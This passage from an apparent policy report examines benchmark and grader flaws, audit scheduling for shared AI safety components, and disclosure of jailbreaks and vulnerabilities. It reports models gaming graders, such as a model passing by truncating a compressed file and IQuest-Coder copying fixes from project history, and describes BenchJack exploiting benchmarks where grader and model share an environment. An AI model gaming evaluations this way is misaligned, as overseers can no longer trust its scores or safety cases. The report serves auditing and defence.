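The score therefore gives only a loose estimate of the model's ability on sound tasks. The model could have passed anywhere from 338 of the 482 sound tasks (70%), if it passed all 249 broken ones, to all 482, if it passed only 105 broken ones.

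*SWE-Bench Pro V2* has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. Its makers, who include people behind the original benchmark, never changed a test to match an instruction. If an instruction omitted something, they added it, and they accepted the new wording only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference answer, used it to solve the task. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. This kept them from loosening a test until models passed, but the new version may be easier than the old one for reasons unrelated to fairness.

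### Graders that accept too much

Developers have a reason to check a task when a model unexpectedly fails it, but a false pass attracts less attention. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore audited solutions that had already passed. For each solution, an AI agent listed what the instruction required and wrote new tests for anything the solution might have missed. A new test counted against the solution only if it checked something the instruction required, the reference answer passed it, and the solution failed it. A second agent reviewed the tests and rejected those that demanded more than the instruction did.

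Yao and colleagues applied this to 8,862 attempts by leading models on five coding benchmarks. Of the 4,487 attempts that had passed, 1,545 (34.4%) violated the instructions. Counting these as failures reduced the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one DeepSWE task, the model had to save data in a smaller file. It cut off the end of the compressed file, which made the file unreadable, but it passed because the official test compared only the sizes.

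The corrected rate of 33.2% may be too low, because Yao and colleagues didn't look for correct solutions that the original tests had rejected. Their method also assumes that the reference answer is right, which the other audits show isn't always true.

Auditors can find lenient graders before a model exploits them by submitting answers that should fail. *Veritas* (2026) took the reference fixes for 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one piece of code from each. In 36 tasks, the grader still gave full marks to a damaged fix. Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's graders accepted only 0.3% of wrong solutions. Both results could be right, since Datacurve tested solutions written by models and *Veritas* tested deliberate near misses. But future models may make different mistakes from those in Datacurve's sample.

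A benchmark can pass an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's rules, and the correct response is to leave the booking alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a program returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

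Zhu and colleagues used such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark claims to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The empty program's success violates task validity, because the program has no ability to apply airline rules. SWE-bench violates outcome validity when its tests pass an incorrect fix.

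Zhu and colleagues found problems of each kind in seven of ten popular benchmarks, and shortcomings in how all ten reported results. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated models' success by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed many errors. The researchers also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, and removed 33 points of overestimation.

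### Graders that a model can deceive

A model can also get a false pass by interfering with the grader. Wang, Li and colleagues built a tool, BenchJack, that searches a benchmark for ways to score well without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, and could get nearly perfect scores on nine of them. Many of the most serious flaws arose because the model and the grader shared an environment, or because the grader relied on information that the model could change.

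This doesn't mean that published scores came from cheating. BenchJack was trying to cheat, while most models are trying to complete the task. But some do take such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a reported SWE-bench score of 81.4% but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history.

In the repair experiments, a coding agent wrote a patch for each benchmark, and the patches blocked almost all of the original attacks. But BenchJack found new attacks when it searched again, and only four of the patched benchmarks had less than half their original share of vulnerable tasks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld (a test of using desktop software). The other benchmarks needed a redesign that kept the model away from the grader. A maintainer who tests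 a repair only against the reported attack could easily mistake such a benchmark for a safe one.

### One parser for every model

A fault in a test harness can affect hundreds of results per model, while a fault in a single task usually affects only one. Many harnesses include a *parser*, which finds the final answer in a model's reply so the grader can compare it with the answer key. If the key lists 1/2 and the parser can't recognize 0.5 as the same number, the grader marks a correct answer wrong.

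Hugging Face ran into this problem on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and replaced the faulty parser in 2025. This changed models' scores even though their answers stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Kydlíček and Gandenberger that assumptions about the format of answers made scores 5.3% too low. Such errors also make comparisons between models less fair, because models write in different styles and a parser tends to give higher scores to those whose style its author expected.

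The people who repaired SWE-Bench Pro found several faults of this kind. One parser assigned test results to the wrong files and lost some failures, which affected 47 tasks. Some tests started up to 128 processes at once and crashed, and the harness could then report that no tests had run. On 253 tasks, the harness tested entire projects instead of the relevant part, so a correct solution could fail because the tests ran out of time or memory.

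Faults in a shared harness can affect other benchmarks that use it. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reports that it found problems in the shared harness Harbor during its first large runs and contributed fixes. It also checked its setup by reproducing a score published by OpenAI. Comparing scores this way can reveal a difference between two harnesses, but not a mistake they share.

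A few simple tests would catch many of these faults. The reference answer should pass and an empty answer should fail, as is now true for all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. It also helps to try an answer that is almost right, as the 36 DeepSWE tasks show. None of these tests would catch a grader that rejects correct answers written in an unfamiliar way, so auditors also need to try a second correct solution.

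### From a wrong score to a release decision

OpenAI says that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases and lead research in the wrong direction. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models.

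Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model truly solves 55% of them. The grader wrongly rejects 24% of correct solutions and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones, the rates Datacurve gave for SWE-Bench Pro. The measured score is

0.55 × (1 − 0.24) + 0.45 × 0.085 = 0.456

or 45.6%. The company concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without the safeguards. Its safety case may be perfectly logical, but one of its premises is false, and someone who reads only the safety case has no way to notice.

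The consequences depend on what the benchmark measures:

| What the benchmark measures | If the grader rejects good answers | If the grader accepts bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, such as hacking | The model seems less dangerous than it is | The model seems more dangerous than it is |
| Safe behavior, such as refusing harmful requests | The model seems less safe than it is | The model seems safer than it is |

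Errors in the top left and bottom right cells are the most worrying because they can lead a company to release a model with too little protection. Errors in the other two cells may cause delay or unnecessary restrictions.

A company rarely bases a release decision on one coding benchmark, and OpenAI gives no example of a release it would have handled differently. The influence of benchmarks on customers is easier to see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. SWE-bench Verified had appeared in product launches and sales presentations for 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it.

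Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of the benchmark's audits, including what the auditors removed and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published the number of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but not which tasks they were, so outsiders can't use its audit to recalculate a model's score. Publishing such lists can reveal answers, however. Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

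### Models that audit the tests for models

Most of these audits used AI models to check benchmarks that are used to test AI models. The auditing model may make the same mistakes as the models being tested, as models that grade answers often do. If both misinterpret an instruction in the same way, the auditor will flag a fair test as faulty, and removing that test will raise the scores of the models that misinterpreted it.

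Another objection is that developers have a motive to find faults in tasks their models fail. OpenAI audited benchmarks with its own agents, and the makers of SWE-Bench Pro helped repair their own benchmark. Even a neutral list of faults can be misused, because a company could remove only the faulty tasks that its model fails. ABA's developers acknowledge this risk and publish the evidence for every finding so that others can contest it.

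The strongest evidence that a test is too strict is a reasonable solution that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of the training set SWE-Gym, required any model that called a test too strict to write such a solution and show that the test rejected it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked each other's work and debated 374 of the tasks, mostly those where their ratings differed or they were unsure. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks. The audit concluded that the tests rejected reasonable solutions in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, with both models agreeing on 963.

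Running the code proves that the test rejects the alternative solution, but not that the alternative is reasonable. The models still had to judge that, and models from two companies can make the same mistake. A harder test for the auditor, which *Veritas* used, is to give it one grader with a known flaw and one correct grader and see whether it can tell them apart.

Expert review provides some evidence that models don't invent most of the faults they report. OpenAI's engineers were more likely than its agents to call a task broken. But engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro found that the flags on 45 of 200 tasks were wrong, including 26 that claimed the instruction gave away the solution. Removing every flagged task without a human check would have discarded dozens of sound tasks.

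Faults that no model flags are harder to measure. OpenAI's engineers saw only the 286 tasks that the automatic filter had selected, so they couldn't find faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* included a final review of the whole set. Its makers repaired the instructions of 119 tasks by adding an unstated requirement, and 94 of these repairs came from the final review and 25 from confirmed flags. Most of the additions were short, such as an exact value or the order of items in a list. An audit team that can't review every task could have engineers read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many faults the models missed.

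## How often to audit a shared component

A component that passes an audit can have a new flaw a month later because its maintainers changed it or something it relies on changed. Auditing it every day would catch such flaws quickly but cost far too much. Engineers have long had this problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. If the generator breaks down, the staff find out only when they test it or the power goes off.

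### Balancing the cost of audits against the cost of flaws

The reliability theorists Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan worked out how often to inspect such equipment. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, covers their model and later versions. The simplest version has three inputs: the cost of an audit (K), the average number of new flaws a year (λ), and the cost of leaving one flaw undetected for a year (c).

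With an audit every T years, the audits cost K/T a year. A flaw is equally likely to arrive at any time between two audits, so on average it waits T/2 for the next one. The yearly cost of audits and flaws together is

K/T + λcT/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

T* = √(2K/λc)

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, a new flaw arrives every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and an undetected flaw costs the component's only user $200,000 a year. The best interval between audits is then 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. The user pays about $32,000 a year for audits and loses about the same amount to flaws.

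If 100 users each bear that loss, c rises to $20 million and the best interval falls to about 23 days. The interval is only ten times shorter because it depends on the square root of c. *Inspection Policies* points out that a classic formula for reordering stock has the same form. A shop that orders more often pays more for deliveries and less for storage.

The chapter also gives an exact condition for a machine that can fail only once before someone repairs it. With the single user's numbers, that condition gives 7.2 months instead of 7.6.

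Nobody knows λ or c precisely, but moderate errors do little harm. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%, so a company could misjudge the rate of new flaws by a factor of four and still get a useful answer.

The cost of an audit is easier to measure, and AI has reduced part of it. The automated benchmark audits described earlier cost roughly $300 for 500 tasks, and at that price the single user would audit every 28 days. But that price doesn't include paying people to check the findings. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing SWE-Bench Pro's flagged tasks, which would cost about $40,000 at $100 an hour.

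### Audits that miss flaws

If each audit has a chance q of finding a particular flaw, the flaw may survive several audits. It waits T/2 for the first one and another T for every audit that misses it. The average number of misses is 1/q − 1, so the mean time to detection is

T(1/q − 1/2)

At q = 2/3, close to the recall measured for one automated benchmark auditor, this equals T, twice as long as with perfect audits. The best interval gets shorter:

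| | One user | 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds every flaw | 7.6 months | 23 days |
| The audit finds each flaw with a chance of 2/3 | 5.4 months | 16 days |

The same model shows how much a better audit is worth. If an audit that finds two thirds of flaws costs $20,000, it is worth paying up to $40,000 for one that finds them all.

These figures assume that audits are independent, so a flaw missed by one audit is as likely as any other to be found by the next. In that case, three audits that each have a recall of two thirds will find 96% of flaws. But some flaws are hard for a given method to find, just as some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. If the auditor always uses a method that reliably finds two thirds of flaws and can't find the rest, each audit still has a recall of two thirds, but three audits, or even 30, will find only 67% of flaws.

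*Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) advises factories to assume that new inspectors or new apparatus will give different results, even on the same items. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives a recent example from the Firefox web browser. A scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release. Mozilla then scanned Firefox with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found. The two scans may have differed in scope and effort, so the numbers don't measure the models' recall. Still, running the first model again probably wouldn't have found most of the 271.

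*Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that take time and sometimes miss failures. But a schedule can't help with flaws the test can't detect, so changing the auditor, the tool or the type of test can be more useful than auditing more often.

### How long flaws survive

Vulnerabilities in ordinary software often last for years. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects lasted, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. The average was about four years overall, and ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. In the audit model, yearly audits would produce a four-year average if each had only a 22% chance of finding a particular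 flaw.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if people were as likely to find an old flaw in the coming year as a new one. This is some evidence that repeated searches by many people with changing tools are close to independent. However, the data include only vulnerabilities that someone eventually found. When the projects adopted fuzzers, tools that feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs, this did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities.

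### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer of them

An audit is more valuable if it reduces the number of flaws left for an attacker to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla doubted that the reduction is large. He examined vulnerability reports for four operating systems and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery as the software aged. Even an analysis biased toward finding a decline estimated that the rate took about 2.5 years to halve. He also found that severe vulnerabilities ran out no faster than others.

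If the supply is very large, attackers are unlikely to rediscover the particular flaw that an auditor found, and publishing it may help them more than it hurts them. Rescorla's condition for disclosure to reduce the cost of break-ins is

p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

where p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw themselves, C₁ is the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and C₂ is the damage after it becomes public. If the two costs are equal, p must be more than one half.

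This argument depends on attackers exploiting published flaws before users install the fix. It doesn't apply to errors in a benchmark's answer key, which nobody can use to break into anything. Correcting one error improves the benchmark even if many others remain.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter reported a more encouraging result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the code at the start of the study. Half of those took at least 2.6 years to be found, but reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of the original vulnerabilities had been found by the end.

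Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people searched, so the decline may partly reflect less searching. Only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data well, so the estimate of two thirds is also uncertain. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code.

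Then, in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One of the bugs was 20 years old, so it was in the code throughout the nine years that Shi and colleagues studied. A falling rate of discovery can mean that few flaws remain, or that searchers have found most of what their current tools can find.

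In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can finally find them all. For code that changes little, this is more plausible than it was in 2004.

Nobody seems to have done comparable long-term studies of guard models or benchmarks. If a benchmark's tasks are fixed, each correction should leave fewer mistakes, as in old code. Retraining a guard model changes its behavior on many inputs at once, so earlier audits provide much less assurance about the new version.

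### What to audit first

An organization that is responsible for many components can't audit them all at once. The model suggests ranking them by the loss to expect from flaws that have arrived since the last audit. For a component last audited t years ago, this is

λct²/2

where c includes the losses of all users. At the best interval, this amount exactly equals K, so an audit is due when the expected loss since the last one reaches the cost of the next.

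The formula combines reach (the number of users), severity (the yearly loss per user), rate of change (which largely determines how often new flaws arrive) and time since the last audit. Time counts twice, because a longer wait allows more flaws to arrive and gives each of them longer to do damage. Here is a hypothetical ranking in which any audit costs $20,000:

| Component | Users | Yearly loss per user from one flaw | New flaws per year | Months since last audit | Expected loss since then |
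|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test harness | 10 | $50,000 | 1 | 12 | $250,000 |
| Model-file scanner | 40 | $100,000 | 2 | 2 | $111,000 |
| Guard model | 100 | $200,000 | 0.5 | 1 | $35,000 |
| Safety dataset | 30 | $100,000 | 0.1 | 3 | $9,000 |

Although the test harness has the fewest users and the mildest flaws, it comes first because nobody has audited it for a year. The dataset can wait. If audits differ in cost, the organization should divide each expected loss by the cost of that audit before ranking the components.

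The number of users is often a guess, since nobody has a census of safety components. How often to audit also depends on whether people would notice a flaw without an audit. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies failures that people can discover either by inspection or by waiting for symptoms. If every flaw in the first example caused an obvious crash after a month, the single user would lose only about $8,300 a year without any audits, which is less than one audit costs. A library that crashes servers therefore needs fewer audits than a grader whose mistakes may never produce a symptom.

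### Fixed dates and triggers

Many new flaws arrive with a new version, not evenly over time as the model assumes. *Inspection Policies* describes Keller's method for failure rates that vary. Inspection frequency should be proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a component that gains flaws four times as fast in a busy month needs auditing twice as often that month.

A new version can also be a reason to audit. If a release has a 10% chance of containing a new flaw and the next regular audit is four months away, a single user's expected loss before that audit is about $6,700. That justifies spending a few thousand dollars to check the changed code, but not $20,000 on a full audit. With 100 users, the combined expected loss over those four months is $670,000.

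A sudden jump in scores is a good reason to audit a benchmark. The new model may be much better, or it may have found the answers online, as one did on hundreds of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Auditors can start with the tasks that the new model passes and earlier models failed.

The release of a more capable AI model is a reason to audit shared components again, even those that haven't changed. The Firefox scans show how much an old audit can miss, and attackers will search the same code once they have a model of similar ability. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks the technology favors defenders if they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Defenders benefit most if they can use a new model before its general release, as Mozilla did.

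An audit prompted by a flaw in related code takes the least effort because the auditors already know what to look for. Oligo searched for code that copied or repeated Meta's mistake and found the same pattern in five other serving frameworks.

An audit that depends on a trigger won't happen if nobody notices the event. A hosted provider may change its model without telling customers, or a website that a benchmark depends on may change its pages. Old flaws that nobody has found produce no event to notice. A sensible policy is to set a maximum time between audits and to audit sooner when a trigger occurs.

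### An attacker who knows the date

The calculation so far assumes that flaws are accidental. An attacker who knows the schedule can plant a flaw the day after an audit, so that it lasts for the whole interval instead of half of it on average. If all flaws were planted this way, the best audit interval for a single user would fall from 7.6 months to 5.4.

Audits on known dates don't catch an attacker who removes the flaw before the auditors arrive. If audits happen every 7.6 months, an attacker who needs the flaw for only a month can always avoid them. If the auditors choose their dates at random, with the same average interval and an equal chance of an audit every day, the chance of at least one audit during that month is about 12%. With an average interval of 23 days, the chance is about 73%.

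However, random dates make accidental flaws last longer. The average rises from 3.8 months to 7.6 because some gaps between audits are long, and a flaw is more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one. Keeping the regular audits and adding a few surprise ones is a reasonable compromise.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an *inspection game*. Consider a supplier that could save G by secretly skipping its safety tests and would lose L if an auditor found out. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is more than

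G/(G + L)

If the supplier would save $100,000 by cheating but risk losing a $400,000 contract, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If an audit detects cheating two thirds of the time, the chance of an audit must be at least 30%. This calculation depends on how much the cheater has to lose, not on what the audit costs. Anonymous criminals may lose little except their effort, so audits are unlikely to deter them.

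*Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a cautious schedule that minimizes the worst expected cost when the chance of failure is unknown. But that schedule is designed for random failures, and an attacker who learns the audit schedule may time an attack to avoid it.

Some attacks are too fast for any periodic audit to catch. The malicious LiteLLM packages that attackers uploaded in March 2026 were available for about two and a half hours, so an audit every 23 days would probably have missed them. Only checking each release automatically, or waiting before installing it, could have protected users.

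### Who pays when everyone benefits

If the 100 users in the example share the cost of an audit every 23 days, each pays about $3,200 a year and loses about the same amount to flaws. For a user who audited the component alone, audits and losses would total about $63,000 a year, so sharing the audits cuts each user's combined cost by 90%.

Each user would do even better if the others paid. A user who stops contributing saves $3,200 a year. If the remaining 99 then choose the best interval for themselves, the time between audits grows by about three hours, which costs the user who left about $16 a year. But if everyone does the same, nobody pays for audits. If only one user pays, and chooses the interval that is best for it alone, the group loses about $3.2 million a year to flaws, ten times as much as with shared audits.

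The vendor of a commercial filter can solve this problem by including the cost of audits in the price. The maintainers of a free library charge nothing, so they need funding from users, a foundation or a government, or a company willing to lend its tools, as Anthropic did for Firefox. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that a European Commission plan from July includes a campaign to secure critical open-source software. Whoever pays for audits should also budget for repairs, since many maintainers already have a backlog of reported flaws.

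### Yearly audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Each company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

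Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the audit requirement starts a year later, though *Policy Pulse* reports that the law takes effect in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the laws in California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement, and the Illinois law carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the mandate to third-party audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

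The Illinois audit examines whether a company has followed the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Each company must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks. An auditor might look at a guard model or a grader while checking this, but the Act doesn't require a technical audit of either. The company pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

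The Act requires companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. They must publish a new report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, but a new version of a shared filter or test harness doesn't by itself trigger any of these requirements.

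Yearly audits are close to the best schedule for the single user in the example, whose audit costs and losses would total $70,000 a year instead of $63,000 at the best interval. For the component with 100 users, yearly audits would raise the combined cost from about $630,000 to $5 million. Companies could reduce this gap by coordinating their audits. If ten companies each audit the same test harness once a year on evenly spaced dates, it will be audited about every five weeks. This works only if they share what they find. The Act lets a company remove trade secrets and security details from the published audit report, and its audit rules don't require anyone to tell a component's other users about a flaw.

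## Whom to tell about a shared flaw, and when

An audit helps a component's other users only if the auditor tells someone who can fix the flaws it finds. But a public warning also reaches attackers, who may exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. Most security researchers therefore practice *coordinated disclosure*: they first tell those who can fix the flaw, then tell the public after an agreed time. The period of secrecy is called an *embargo*.

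Deciding whom to tell about a flaw, and when, is fairly simple when one company makes and repairs the product. It is harder for a shared component, because dozens of organizations may need to act and the person who found the flaw may not know who they are.

### From a finding to a public notice

The finder first has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it on a specific version. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli of GitHub's Security Lab says that a person checks every report before the lab sends it, and that each report includes a working demonstration. The lab has a 95% fix rate. For a guard model, the finder should show that a whole class of harmful requests gets through, because every filter misses some requests and a single miss proves little.

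The next step is to look for other projects with the same flaw. Public dependency lists show many of the projects that load the component. Searching for the faulty code itself can reveal copies, as in the ShadowMQ case, and searching the records on sites such as Hugging Face can reveal derived models. It is best to do this before publishing anything, because attackers can use a notice about the original to find the same flaw in the copies.

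The finder should tell the component's maintainers first, since their fix helps everyone who loads it. People who maintain copies need a separate report because they will have to repair the code themselves. If there are too many people to contact, or the maintainers don't reply, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organization that contacts the affected companies and arranges the timing. Anthropic aims to contact a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, under its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

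The finder and the maintainers then set a publication date and agree on what would bring it forward, such as a leak or an attack that uses the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret until then is harder for open-source projects because anyone can read their code changes. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, considers a public patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix. Maintainers who want to keep the flaw secret therefore have to prepare the patch in private.

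The public notice should list the affected versions, the fixed version and anything users can do in the meantime. The flaw also needs an entry in a public vulnerability database. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that missing or late entries leave other projects without prompt warning of the updates they need. Ideally, all the affected projects publish together. XGrammar's notice came out six days before vLLM's, so attackers could read about a weakness in vLLM before its own maintainers had announced it.

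### Where to report a flaw in an AI model

Many AI companies give researchers nowhere to send a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no reporting channel and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards.

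Companies often exclude reports of jailbreaks and harmful output, which are how a flaw in a shared guard model usually shows up. The sample came from a market research firm's product lists, so it provides little evidence about the volunteers who maintain open-source libraries and benchmarks.

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to fill in a separate form for each company, because recipients don't normally pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name or left other details to an open-ended answer. A developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

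The FLARE-AI form has six required questions, and the first answers determine which others appear. It produces one machine-readable report, which the user can send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. Recipients can include the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a long-established coordinator. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. FLARE-AI removes much of the paperwork, but the recipients still have to act, and the report can't reach users of a component if nobody has identified them.

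### Agreements that keep jailbreaks secret

Some companies accept reports of jailbreaks only from people who sign a non-disclosure agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that these agreements are far too broad. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants can't discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's rule covers even problems it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. This is the most serious objection for a shared flaw, because an agreement with one company could keep all the others from hearing about it.

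Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that the companies grade reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and that governments and the public can't learn how often safeguards fail. People outside the programs may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed one developer about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request and received only an automatic reply.

The main reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the company blocks it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this. Google has no disclosure program for jailbreaks because it believes that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers to collect reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear creating a record that could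 help someone sue them. This account comes from the companies' critics, and the companies may have other reasons.

A jailbreak may need to stay secret for longer than a software bug, because a retrained filter may still miss a variation of the original request, while a patch usually removes the bug. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal allows for this by keeping full prompts and harmful outputs under NDA, but it would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

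Anthropic already has a program much like this for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anyone can take part without an NDA and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Allowing such reports for weapons-related jailbreaks would add some risk of leaks, but forbidding confidential warnings leaves the other companies' models exposed until someone else reports the problem. Google is becoming more open about ordinary vulnerabilities. Under its *Expanding Transparency*, it will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

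### A model of the best deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long to wait before making a flaw public. In the model, a public body sets a deadline and the vendor decides when to release a fix. Users face some risk during the embargo because attackers may find the flaw themselves, and a greater risk if the flaw becomes public before the fix is ready. Working faster costs the vendor more, and the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically takes longer than would be best for everyone. A deadline counters this by making delay more expensive for the vendor.

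A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that finishing a fix in t days costs the vendor a/t, and that users lose s for each day of the embargo. The total cost is

a/t + st

which is lowest at t = √(a/s). If the vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses, its own costs are lowest at √(4a/s), twice as long.

Let a be $8.1 million and s be $1,000 a day. The best fix time for everyone is then 90 days, but a vendor with no deadline takes 180. Suppose users lose $10,000 a day once an unfixed flaw is public. The vendor will then meet any deadline of 57 days or more, but it won't pay to work faster. Under a 30-day deadline, it releases the fix on day 57, so the flaw is public and unfixed for 27 days. The total cost is about $441,000, compared with $180,000 under a 90-day deadline and $225,000 with no deadline.

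AI may have made attackers more likely to find a flaw during the embargo, and it may have made fixes cheaper. These changes have different effects:

| | Vendor's choice without a deadline | Best for everyone | Shortest deadline the vendor will meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 180 days | 90 days | 57 days |
| Losses during the embargo are four times as high | 90 days | 45 days | 57 days |
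| The same, and fixes cost a quarter as much | 45 days | 23 days | 28 days |

A 30-day deadline works only in the last case. If attackers have become faster but vendors haven't, the vendor will miss it.

In Arora, Telang and Xu's full model, a longer embargo doesn't always lead to a better patch. The best embargo is also shorter if some users can protect themselves without the patch.

### Evidence that deadlines work

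*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used records of real vulnerabilities and found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 4% chance of releasing a patch in a given week would have a chance of almost 10% after disclosure. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. The data are old, and they measure the effect of publishing a flaw, which may differ from the effect of threatening to publish it.

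Google Project Zero's experience is better evidence on whether deadlines work. For more than a decade, its researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date, and many fixes took over six months. After they introduced a 90-day deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero chose these examples, and the vendors may have had other reasons to improve. Still, by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws under deadline.

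That figure includes flaws fixed during a 14-day grace period. Since Project Zero introduced the grace period in 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (85%) within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. With no grace period, up to 15% could have become public without a fix, though some vendors would probably have worked faster.

### The rules now in force

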